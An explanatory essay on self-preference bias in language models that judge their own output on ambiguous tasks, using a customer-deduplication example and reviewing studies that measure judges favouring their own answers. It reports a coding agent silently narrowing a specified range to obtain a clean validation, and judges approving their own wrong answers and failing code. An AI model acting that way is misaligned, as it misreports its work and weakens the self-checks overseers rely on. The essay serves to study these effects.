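# Self-preference bias when language models judge their own interpretation of an ambiguous task

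## How a model comes to judge its own reading of a task

Developers use language models to check work, and the model that checks an answer is often the one that wrote it. Such a model tends to favour its own output, which researchers call self-preference bias. If the request was ambiguous, the model has already settled on one meaning by the time it checks the answer, and it may check the answer against that meaning alone.

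Take the request "remove the duplicate customers from this list", which a user sends with five rows of data:

| Row | Name | Email | Postal address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana Ruiz | ana@work | 14 Mill Lane |
| 2 | Ana Ruiz | ana@home | 14 Mill Lane |
| 3 | Tom Hale | hale@family | 3 Park Row |
| 4 | Beth Hale | hale@family | 3 Park Row |
| 5 | Tom Hale | hale@family | 3 Park Row |

"Duplicate" may mean that two rows share an email address, or that they share a name and a postal address. If the model matches rows by email, it deletes rows 4 and 5 and returns rows 1, 2 and 3. If it matches them by name and postal address, it deletes rows 2 and 5 and returns rows 1, 3 and 4. Both results have three rows, so a row count would not distinguish them. But the email version still lists Ana Ruiz twice and omits Beth Hale.

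Suppose the model identifies duplicates by email address. It writes a line of code that keeps the first row for each address, runs it, and returns three rows. The user, or an automatic step in the surrounding software, then asks whether the work is correct. The model looks for an email address that occurs twice, finds none, and approves the list.

That search was a real test because it could have exposed an error in the code, such as treating "hale@family" and "Hale@family" as different addresses. But the test and the code came from the same interpretation, under which Beth Hale's row was a duplicate. A *reading* is one interpretation of what a request asks for, and the *first reading* is the one on which the model based its original output. A model *ratifies* an output when it approves it because the output fits the reading that produced it, without testing that reading against others, as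 the model in the example did with its list.

Both readings are ordinary. HubSpot, which makes customer-management software, removes duplicate contacts automatically by email address. For manual review, it flags possible duplicates by comparing names, phone numbers, zip codes and company names as well as emails. A third reading comes from the tools that a model would probably use. In pandas, a Python library for tables of data, the function that drops duplicates compares all columns unless the programmer names some of them, so by default it would delete only row 5. The function also has a setting for which copy to keep (the first, the last or none), which the user didn't specify either. A *specification gap* is a detail of the task that a request leaves open.

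Studying the five rows more closely would not fill the gap. In *Entity Resolution in Practice*, Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026) describe a record-matching system they built at Walmart. They call what counts as a match a "business decision" that cannot be made from the data alone. Their example is two food-court tenants that share a phone number but are separate businesses. The team put such rules in a written specification that people can inspect.

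### Judges, and where models judge themselves

A *judge* is a language model that someone asks to score, compare or approve outputs, and each output it evaluates is a *candidate*. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a test of judges on programming tasks, writes the arrangement as

J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q)

where p is the task, r the candidate or candidates, q the instruction to judge, and J the verdict. The sign ⊕ means only that the parts go into one prompt. For the customer list, p is the user's request, with the word "duplicate" as open as it was before. Unless q or the context adds something, the judge has to supply a meaning for it, just as the author of the candidate did.

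In pointwise judging, the judge sees one candidate and scores it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt for a rating from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two candidates and picks the better one. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) also allow a tie and run every comparison in both orders, because judges are sensitive to which candidate comes first.

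The judging format affects whether a judge sees more than one reading of an ambiguous task. A pointwise judge of the customer list sees only the version based on email and would have to raise any other reading itself. A pairwise judge might see one list from each reading, which at least makes the difference visible. If both lists are based on email, the comparison tests only how well each carries out that reading. Some judges also receive a *reference answer* as the standard of correctness. Whoever wrote the reference has chosen the reading, and a reference list that includes Beth Hale would immediately show that the model's version differs.

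In self-evaluation, the judge and the writer of a candidate are the same underlying model. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng use the word "self" in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* without supposing that a model has any notion of itself. They point out that the model receives different prompts as writer and as judge, and can behave differently in each role.

One place this happens is in agents, which are models that act through tools, for example by editing files or sending email. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) mention coding agents that review their own proposed changes and assistants that decide whether their own next action is safe to execute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described a system that builds whole applications over several hours. In one version, the agent writing the code was told to evaluate its own work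 at the end of each stage, before a separate evaluator tested it.

A model may also have to rank its own answers alongside others in a benchmark. Mahbub and Feng (2025) note in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* that model judges now often replace human raters there.

Training is the most extreme case of self-judgment, because the verdict changes the model. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model, Qwen 3.6-27B, for every job. Starting from a document that describes desired behaviour, the model writes ethical dilemmas and, for each, a *rubric*, a list of criteria for scoring an answer. It then checks that its own sample answers pass or fail the rubric as intended. The accepted tasks came to 14,274 prompts. In the reinforcement-learning version, the model also scores its training answers, and the reward is the share of rubric criteria an answer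 meets multiplied by the share of the document's sections it respects. This kind of training reduced harmful behaviour on outside tests, so a model's verdicts on itself can be informative. But where the document leaves a point open, the same model would settle it both when writing the rubric and when applying it.

### Slips, misreadings and open choices

An approved answer can be wrong for different reasons, which call for different checks. The model may have carried out its reading incorrectly, as with the capital letter in "Hale@family". A check that uses the same reading can find this kind of mistake. Or the model may have adopted a *misreading*, a reading that the wording and context of the request rule out. An example is deleting every customer who shares a surname with another, since nobody would assume that two customers are the same just because both are called Hale.

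Context can make an otherwise reasonable reading wrong. If the user had said earlier that the list was for posting one printed catalogue to each person, then identifying people by email address would be plainly wrong, because Ana Ruiz would get two copies and Beth Hale none. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its wording and the available context together are not enough to determine the intended actions. The same words may therefore be underspecified in one conversation and clear in another.

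An *ambiguous request* is one whose wording and context allow at least two reasonable readings. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, add that the readings must lead to different answers. Their example is a database query, "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. The added condition usefully excludes requests where the choice of reading doesn't affect the answer. For example, if every person on a customer list had exactly one email address and nobody shared one, identifying customers by email would return the same rows as identifying them by name and address. Saparina and Lapata observe that models often answer ambiguous requests using one interpretation without mentioning the others.

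In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) start with clear programming tasks and make them ambiguous by removing the goal, removing a technical constraint, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. The word "duplicate" is closest to the vague term, but it does not look vague, and a model could easily overlook it.

It is not always clear whether a model has misread a task or made a reasonable choice. *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026) compares two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on simulated detector data. Their instructions specified signals with "SNR in [7,50]", a signal-to-noise ratio between 7 and 50. Codex drew signals from the whole range and recorded one missed detection, at 7.97. Claude Code raised the lower limit to 8, the detection threshold, and did not mention the change. The paper describes this both as a divergent reading of an ambiguous instruction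 and as pursuing a clean validation, in which the pipeline detects every signal, instead of the specified goal. The second description seems better, since the instruction explicitly gives 7 as the lower limit. Still, someone who knew that the threshold was 8 might have wondered whether the 7 was deliberate, and neither agent asked.

The user may also not have decided what they want. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) distinguishes a speaker who words a settled intention ambiguously from one whose intention is still unsettled. It illustrates the second case with an invented manager who asks a colleague to look into an account, receives a written risk analysis, and says it isn't what was needed but cannot say what was. The person with the customer list may be equally undecided, having never considered that a couple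 might share an email address. If so, there is no right answer for a judge to recover. The judge could soundly report only that the list is correct if "duplicate" means "same email address", and that the user should say whether it does.

### Self-preference and justified preference

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of others. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) notes that some researchers call it self-enhancement bias. The preference can be justified. A strong model that compares its answers with a weak model's should usually prefer its own, because they are usually better. Chen and colleagues call this kind of preference legitimate and reserve *harmful self-preference* for cases in which the judge favours its own output even though that output is objectively worse.

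A model's correct and incorrect choices of its own answer need separate counts, because the total doesn't show how often the model picks its own answer when that answer is wrong. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and its own answer is correct in 80 of them. If it picks its own answer 90 times, up to 80 of those picks may be right, but at least 10 must be wrong. The wrong picks all come from the 20 pairs where its own answer was incorrect, so it chose its own answer in at least half of those pairs.

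Where no answer key exists, researchers need another standard for checking a model's judgments. Panickssery and colleagues asked human raters how much the candidates differed in quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank a panel of outside judges gives the same answer. A judge can show self-preference without being able to tell which output is its own. In the study's blind condition, the judges did not know which model had written each answer, so the study calls the effect an affinity for a model's own output.

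Suppose the model compares its own customer list with a rival's list based on names and addresses, and picks its own. That preference is legitimate if the user meant email addresses and harmful if the user meant people. The judge cannot tell from its prompt which one the user meant.

A judge may favour the product of its first reading for three reasons. The first is familiar style. Models tend to give higher scores to text they find more predictable, and a model's own text is predictable to it, an explanation that Khullar and colleagues take from earlier work. The second is agreement in content, which Mahbub and Feng call *shared belief*. In the example, the model would assume that an email address identifies a customer both when it writes and when it judges. The third is that the earlier answer appears in the conversation as the model's own turn. This can raise the rating of an output even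 when its text is unchanged, an effect that Khullar and colleagues call *self-attribution bias* and distinguish from self-preference. These causes can combine, and removing one may leave another in place. For instance, moving the check to a fresh conversation removes the earlier turn, but the model may still make the same assumption about email addresses.

Most of the studies that can identify harmful self-preference use tasks with one right answer. Earlier work often used open-ended tasks, such as the news summaries in Panickssery and colleagues' study. Chen and colleagues object that bias is hard to separate from real differences in quality on such tasks, so they used mathematics, factual questions and code, and scored the judges only on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. Mahbub and Feng likewise discard pairs of comparable quality. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*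 also advises evaluation designers against ambiguity, recommending tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Such designs leave out pairs like the two customer lists, each of which is correct on its own reading.

We can therefore only infer what these studies imply for ambiguous tasks, and the inference can go either way. A judge that keeps its own answer when a fact contradicts it would probably also keep a first reading that nothing contradicts. But a judge that favors its own wrong answer to a mathematics problem may be unable to solve the problem, whereas listing two meanings of "duplicate" takes no special skill, and a model might well do it if the prompt asked.

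## Why approval says little about which reading was meant

Suppose two users send the same customer list with the same request to remove the duplicates. One wants a single row per email address, and the other wants a single row per person. The model returns the email version to both and then judges its own work. It gets the same prompt for judging in both cases, so it will approve the list equally often in both, however capable it is.

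A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. Here the evidence is that the judge approved a particular list:

P(approve | request, list, user meant emails) ÷ P(approve | request, list, user meant people) = 1

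Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. If 70% of the people who send this request mean emails, the odds are 70 to 30 both before and after the judge approves the list. Approval therefore isn't evidence about what the user meant, though it can still be good evidence that the code works.

The argument assumes that the judge sees nothing about the user that whoever wrote the list did not see. *The Verification Tax*, a 2026 paper on auditing AI systems, proves a similar result about calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Two situations with different calibration errors can look identical to a judge that sees only inputs and outputs. The judge then gives the same estimate for both, so it must be wrong about at least one, and neither a better judge nor more evaluations would help. But *The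 Verification Tax* also reports that a model's confidence tracks whether its answers are correct. A judge without an answer key can therefore learn some things, but only those reflected in what it sees.

The same structure appears in Condorcet's jury theorem, which states that if each juror is right more often than not, and the jurors err independently, a large enough majority is almost certainly right. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that real jurors all see the same evidence, and the truth affects their votes only through that evidence. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, it can mislead every juror. They prove that as the jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the probability that the shared evidence, which for an ambiguous request is the text, is not misleading.

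### An example with 1,000 requests

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 1,000 people send the same ambiguous request, which has two readings, A and B. For the customer list, A could be matching by email and B matching by name and address. 700 people mean A and 300 mean B, but what each person means doesn't affect which reading the model picks, because the text is the same. The model answers A 900 times and B 100 times. A judge then approves each output whose reading matches its own.

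Before any review, 270 of the 900 A outputs (30%) go to people who meant B, and 70 of the 100 B outputs go to people who meant A. In total, 340 of the 1,000 outputs, or 34%, follow the wrong reading.

| Review | Approved A outputs | Approved B outputs | Approved outputs with the wrong reading | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all outputs go out) | 900 | 100 | 340 | 34% |
| Judge keeps the first reading 95% of the time | 855 | 95 | 323 | 34% |
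| Judge rereads afresh, choosing A 90% of the time | 810 | 10 | 250 | 30.5% |
| Judge always chooses A | 900 | 0 | 270 | 30% |

The judge that usually keeps the first reading approves 950 of the 1,000 outputs. It rejects 5% of both the right and the wrong outputs, so 34% of the approved outputs are wrong, the same share as before judging.

The judge that rereads afresh ignores the first reading and chooses between A and B in the same proportions as the author did. It does slightly better because it rejects most B outputs, which are more often wrong. But 30% of the A outputs it approves are still wrong, and so are 70% of the B outputs. The likelihood ratio is 1 for each kind of output, and the judge has only changed the mix. If *a* is the proportion of approved outputs that follow reading A, the share wrong is

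0.3*a* + 0.7(1 − *a*) = 0.7 − 0.4*a*

This falls to 30% when every approved output follows A, and no judge can get below that without outside information.

Even the small gain depends on what happens to the 180 outputs that the fresh judge rejects, half of which were right. If the model rewrites them to fit the judge's readings, all 1,000 outputs follow those readings, 90% of which are A, so the share wrong goes back to 34%. If the model instead asks those 180 users what they meant and follows their answers, the answers correct the 90 errors among the rejected outputs. Only the 250 approved errors remain, or 25% of the total.

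Outside information can help far more than rereading. Suppose the judge could see a company record that indicates the right meaning nine times in ten, and it approved only outputs that matched the record. It would approve 628 outputs, and 34 of them (5.4%) would be wrong. For an A output, the likelihood ratio would be 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9.

### Locating a gap and resolving it

*Locating* a specification gap means noticing that a request leaves something open, and *resolving* it means finding out what the user wanted. A judge can locate the gap in the customer request from the text and data alone, by noticing that Tom and Beth Hale share an email address and asking whether they count as one customer. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested the two abilities separately by asking models whether a question was ambiguous and then giving them the same question to answer. The models could recognise ambiguity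 but rarely asked for clarification.

Self-preference would make a judge less likely to locate the gap. In the example, all 1,000 requests are ambiguous, but the only sign of this is that the judge sometimes disagrees with the output. The judge that keeps its first reading disagrees 50 times, and the one that interprets each request afresh disagrees 180 times. A judge that listed the possible readings might flag all 1,000. However, the claim that a judge with self-preference would keep its first reading is an inference, and the 95% in the example is an assumption.

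Finding out which reading was meant takes context, a convention or an answer from the requester. Earlier messages might show what the list is for. A company might have a rule that an email address identifies a customer, which would settle the question for its own staff. A looser convention, such as most people meaning emails, shows only which reading is more likely. If neither context nor a firm rule settles it, someone has to ask the requester.

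Contract lawyers make a similar distinction. The legal publisher Nolo defines a patent ambiguity as one in the language of the document, and a latent ambiguity as one that emerges only in connection with outside circumstances. The standard example of a latent ambiguity is *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an English case from 1864. Raffles agreed to sell 125 bales of Surat cotton "to arrive ex 'Peerless' from Bombay". Two ships called Peerless sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. Raffles offered the cotton from the December ship, and the buyers refused it because they had meant the October one.

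Raffles's lawyer argued that the choice of ship was immaterial because the name meant only that the contract would end if the vessel was lost on the voyage. The judges were not persuaded. One of them, Pollock, compared the contract to a purchase of wine from a particular estate in a country with two estates of that name. The buyers' lawyer, Mellish, conceded that the contract itself did not show that any particular Peerless was meant. But he said that once it appeared that there were two, the parties could bring outside evidence of what each had intended. If they had intended different ships, he argued, there was no agreement. The Court of Exchequer stopped him there and gave judgment for the buyers without stating reasons.

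Rereading the contract could not have helped, because its words fit both ships equally well and contained no sign that there were two. A reader with a list of sailings could have found the ambiguity but still would not have known which ship either party meant.

The modern American rule, which Open Casebook's *Formation* reprints from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, depends on what each party knew. If the parties attach materially different meanings to their words and neither has reason to know the other's, there is no agreement. But if one party knows what the other means, and the other is unaware of any difference, the unaware party's meaning prevails. So facts outside the words determine both whether there is a contract and what it requires.

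*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) suggests that the law's allowance for several equally reasonable meanings should perhaps extend to text that language models produce. The comparison with a user's request is imperfect, because a contract needs two people to agree, whereas only the user's meaning counts when a model removes duplicates. The user's case is easier because a user with a settled intention can state it, while the cotton traders could both have testified honestly and still have had no shared meaning to find.

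### What a second look can correct

The best objection to the argument is that models don't extract everything from a text the first time they read it. In classical information theory, processing a signal cannot add information about its source (the data processing inequality). But Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that the classical measure of information ignores the limits of whoever receives the signal. They instead measure the information that an observer with limited computing power can use, which computation can create. For example, a long conversation may settle what "duplicate" means, and a model may still miss it.

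*Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) describes how checking an answer might reveal what the model missed. It treats a problem as a set of constraints that a correct answer must satisfy. Its theoretical analysis assumes that a model tends to account for explicit constraints and miss implicit ones, but that checking a wrong answer can expose a constraint the answer violates. It also assumes that the model will take this constraint into account once it has stated it. These assumptions are plausible. If the user had mentioned posting a catalogue to each person, a judge checking the email version might find that Beth Hale would get nothing.

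A second look at the request would correct a misreading, but it would not get below the 30% floor in the example, where the text leaves both readings open. Both customer lists satisfy everything the user said, so checking either one against the request reveals no error. In practice, a careful reader could often settle some of the requests that look ambiguous, and a second look may help a good deal with those.

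On the second look, the model can also favour the reading that most people mean, which explains the fall from 34% to 30.5%. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) gives a general account of this kind of gain, called *sharpening*, in which a model scores its own responses and shifts towards those it is most certain of. In one version, the model draws up to 50 responses and keeps the one it assigns the highest probability. This often improved accuracy over the model's ordinary output on the tasks they tested. Huang and colleagues accept that sharpening cannot add information to the model, but it makes the model's existing knowledge easier to use.

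Sharpening can in principle lead a model to the right answer on a mathematics problem, because the same answer is right for everyone. With the 1,000 requests, the most it can do is make the model always choose A, which is wrong for 300 people. Taking a majority vote over many fresh readings would have the same result.

The model's preferred reading also may not be the most popular one. Suppose the proportions were reversed, so that 700 people meant B and 300 meant A, while the model still preferred A. Before review, 66% of the outputs would be wrong. The fresh judge would again approve 820 outputs, and 69.5% of those would be wrong, so the review would slightly raise the error rate.

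Even when most people mean the favourite reading, the gain comes with a loss for those who mean the other one. Without review, 30 of the 300 people who mean B get what they want. The fresh judge approves only three of those 30 outputs, and a judge that always chooses A approves none. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue that this sort of tendency matters more in a language model than in a person because so many users ask the same system questions. They also accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful.

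### Whether a judge can set its beliefs aside

Mahbub and Feng argue that self-preference cannot be removed completely, because shared beliefs still sway a judge even when two answers are similar in style. Removing it would require judges to give verdicts "decoupled from their beliefs about what is correct". Mahbub and Feng conclude that a more plausible aim is to stop judges from relying too heavily on their existing beliefs.

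Mahbub and Feng count any case in which a judge picks its own answer as self-preference, whether or not the choice is justified. By that definition, a false belief can cause self-preference, because it will sometimes lead a judge to pick its own wrong answer. But the judge would also pick another model's answer if it reflected the same belief, so the mistake need not involve any preference for its own answers.

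Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define self-preference more narrowly, which separates it from the judge's beliefs. They measure how much more likely a judge is to vote for its own wrong answer than for an equally wrong answer from another model. On the reading-comprehension questions that Mahbub and Feng used, three judges gave their own wrong answers between 30% and 35% of the vote. Compared with how they voted on other models' wrong answers, only Llama-4-Scout still favoured itself, by 6.5 percentage points, and the other two judges favoured the other models. The results were consistent, though less precise, when the comparison used only answers that made the same mistake as the judge. Self-preference in this sense can therefore disappear even when the judge's beliefs stay the same.

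Other evidence is mixed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared pool. The sets had no writing style to recognise, although each model's choices followed a distinctive pattern. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made each selection. Selecting constraints is closer to choosing a reading than the tasks in most experiments are, but it is a matter of taste, and the result may not carry over to beliefs about what a user meant. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, every medical judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked it. The effect appeared with authorship hidden, and revealing who had written the answers reduced it by only about 8%.

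A judge can be useful on an ambiguous request even if it favors one reading. When asked for the possible readings instead of a verdict, it can report that some users mean people while rating emails as the more common meaning. Removing self-preference achieves less when the judge must choose one reading. The fresh judge in the example has no bias toward its earlier answer, but it still approves 250 outputs that serve the wrong reading.

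## Judging experiments in which the right answer is known

To tell harmful self-preference from the justified kind, an experimenter needs a standard of quality that doesn't come from the judge. Since 2024, researchers have tried human votes, answer keys, software tests and panels of other models. Much of the bias reported in early work disappears under stricter comparisons, but some judges favour their own wrong answers even under the strictest ones.

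### Two early explanations

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models favour their own outputs because of *self-recognition*, the ability to tell their own outputs from those of others. GPT-4 could pick out its own news summaries with 73.5% accuracy. It also preferred them by a much wider margin than human raters did, who chose GPT-4's summaries over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time. The team then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with it. They accepted that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

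Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggested a simpler cause. *Perplexity* measures how unpredictable a model finds a text, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity for it. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models, and defined bias as

Bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people prefer it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people prefer that one)

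GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases where they preferred its answer (94.5%), but in only 118 of the 278 cases where they preferred the other model's (42.5%). The difference between these rates gives it a bias of 0.52, the highest of the eight judges. This figure probably overstates its self-preference. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, so some of the 278 cases where they didn't were presumably close calls on which a fair judge could disagree with them.

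Wataoka and colleagues then compared answers with similar perplexity, meaning that the judge found them about equally predictable. In four of the six open models, the judge chose its own answers about as often as it chose other models' answers. This supports the explanation that judges favor a familiar style. But the researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, so they could not test the explanation on it.

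### Separating preference from quality

Chen and colleagues, whose questions had known answers, asked eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to compare their own answers with those of seven other models. From the pairs with exactly one correct answer, they calculated two quantities, averaged over the opponents:

Legitimate self-preference ratio = own correct answers chosen ÷ all own answers chosen

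Harmful self-preference propensity = own wrong answers chosen ÷ all pairs in which the judge's own answer is the wrong one

On the mathematics problems, the strongest model, Qwen2.5-72B, had a legitimate ratio of about 97% and a harmful propensity of 86%. Nearly all of its own answers that it chose were right, but it also chose most of its own wrong answers. This is possible because the model was seldom wrong. In an invented example, a model judges 1,000 pairs. Its own answer is right in 960 of them, and it picks all 960. Its answer is wrong in the other 40, and it picks 34 of those. Of the 994 answers of its own that it picks, 96.6% are right, but it has still picked 85% of its wrong answers.

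Stronger models generally had a higher harmful propensity. The trend was clear on mathematics and factual questions but less clear on code. Stronger models were also more accurate judges overall.

Open-ended tasks have no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group, replaced it in *Beyond the Surface* with *gold judgments*, the combined votes of three models that were not under test. Their DBG score (for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is

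DBG = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer − share in which the gold judges pick that answer

For example, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama, judging the same pairs, preferred Qwen's 50% of the time. The gold judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, which gives Qwen a DBG score of −2.2 points. So despite the gap between the two models' judgments, Qwen if anything underrated its own answers. The gold judges are also fallible, and agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 sampled pairs.

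DBG scores were lower for larger models. When Qwen models of different sizes judged their answers against Llama-3.1-70B's, the score was 41.7% for the smallest, with half a billion parameters, and 2.1% for the one with 14 billion. This seems to contradict the finding that stronger models more often defend their errors, but the two measures have different denominators. An identity from Roytburg and colleagues connects them:

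Overall bias = (share of pairs where own answer is worse × how often the judge picks it) − (share where own answer is better × how often the judge rejects it)

The invented model above never rejects its own correct answers, so its overall bias is 4% × 85%, or 3.4 percentage points. A weaker model might be wrong in 60% of pairs, pick its wrong answer in half of those, and reject a fifth of its correct answers. Its overall bias would be (60% × 50%) − (40% × 20%), or 22 points. The stronger model has a much smaller overall bias but is much more likely to approve a mistake when it makes one (85% versus 50%). The approval rate for mistakes matters more to someone relying on a self-check, who wants to know what happens when the answer is wrong.

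Another approach is to compare only answers of about the same quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had two models score every answer out of 10 and kept pairs whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer in these pairs, then subtracted a baseline taken from comparisons that didn't include its own answers. Across 20 models, more capable models were not reliably less biased, and were sometimes more biased. Whether the paired answers were equal in quality is rather uncertain, though, because the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the gap allowed within a pair.

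In the medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, every model ranks all the answers to a question, from 1 for the best downwards, and

Answer Rank Bias = average rank the other judges give an answer − rank its own model gives it

A positive value means that a model ranks its own answer higher than the other models do. Writing well does not raise a model's value, because all the models rank the same text.

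### Software tests and medical answers

Perhaps judges favour themselves only when the criteria are loose enough to allow it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave 12 judges yes-or-no criteria that a program could also check. In IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts, the criteria were instructions such as using no commas. In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they were 5,685 software tests, and the judge had to say whether the code met each one. Their main measure compares a judge's mistakes about itself with its mistakes about others:

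Ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5 marked as passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed (128 of 337), but on average only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' code had failed, a ratio of about 20. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 caught nearly all of the other models' errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked as passed 30% of its own failures and 17% of others', a ratio of 1.8. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two.

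A strong model's mistakes may be subtler, and so harder for any judge to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing GPT-5's code with that of one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as the other model's. This is strong evidence that GPT-5 favors its own code, although two programs that fail the same test may not be equally convincing.

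They also tested the two early explanations on the nine judges with openly available weights. If predictability were the whole cause, the bias should disappear among texts that a judge finds similarly predictable. In the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 1.03 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, but 0.94 on IFEval. The higher quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to give reliable figures. These results count against perplexity as a complete explanation, but not decisively, because a quarter of all outputs covers a wide range of perplexity and a judge's own outputs may well be among the more predictable ones in it. The HealthBench ratio is also barely above 1.

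Self-recognition did better. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. This fits Panickssery and colleagues' account, but a judge could instead be more inclined to claim code as its own because it thinks the code is correct.

HealthBench has no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models as the standard. After they adjusted for GPT-5's general leniency, it still favored its own answers by 4 to 5 points out of 100. The two Llama judges were harder on their own answers than on other models' answers, so self-preference evidently varies between models, even on one benchmark.

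All the judges in the medical study did show self-preference, by a different measure. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each. Even with the model names hidden, a judge on average placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). Without the scoring criteria, the effect was similar, at 1.26 positions. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, it was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

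GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94. Its published win rate implies that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 had a bias of only 0.97, but the other judges ranked its answers at about 2.0 and the highest possible rank is 1, so its bias could hardly have been larger. The size of a judge's rank bias therefore depends partly on how good its answers are, even though the measure holds each answer fixed.

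Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the study does not yet show which judge was right in any particular case. But the true ranks of eight answers must average 4.5, and the eight judges ranked their own answers about 3.4 on average, where 1 is best. Some of them must therefore have overrated their own work. They may not have favored it because it was theirs, since a judge could also overrate an answer because it holds the beliefs that the answer was based on.

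### How much of the bias is ordinary misjudgment

The main criticism of the field, made by Roytburg and colleagues, is that earlier studies counted much of the judges' guessing as self-preference because they never checked how the same judge treats other models' errors on the same questions. Harmful self-preference can appear only on questions that the judge got wrong, and those tend to be questions it finds hard. A judge that guesses at random will pick the wrong answer half the time, whether that answer is its own or another model's.

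The narrower definition of self-preference introduced earlier uses a correction called the Evaluator Quality Baseline. Suppose the correct answer to a math problem is 12, the judge originally answered 15, and a reference model answered 12.

1. The judge compares its own solution, ending in 15, with the reference solution. It gives its own solution, say, a 54% probability of being the better one.
2. The experimenters find another model that also got the problem wrong, perhaps answering 18.
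3. The judge compares that model's solution with the same reference solution and gives the wrong one, say, 50%.
4. The experimenters subtract the second figure from the first. The judge's excess preference for its own error is 4 percentage points, not 54.

In symbols, with *J* the judge, *K* the other model and *R* the reference, and with *s* the probability that the judge votes for the first answer of the two,

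Δ*s* = *s*(answer of *J*, answer of *R*) − *s*(answer of *K*, answer of *R*)

If several other models also failed the question, the experimenters average over them. They then average Δ*s* over all the questions and test whether the result is greater than zero. If it isn't, the judge has shown no special preference for its own answers, even if it often votes for them.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier experiments in this way, on 37,448 queries. They estimate that the baseline could cut measurement error by 89.6%, and only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. Since about half of the findings remained significant, the 89.6% is better understood as the average proportion of the measured bias that the baseline accounts for. A plain-language summary on the paper's conference page instead describes it as the proportion of reported instances with no true self-preference.

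Individual judges also differed widely from the average. Some judges' figures fell below zero, meaning that they were harder on their own errors than on others', and these count as reductions of more than 100%. On the mathematics problems, the average reduction was nearly 99%, but one judge kept more than a third of its original figure. The table lists some judges that lost their apparent bias and some that kept part of it.

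| Task | Judge | Vote for its own wrong or inferior answer | Excess over other models' | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6% | −5.1 points | 144 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
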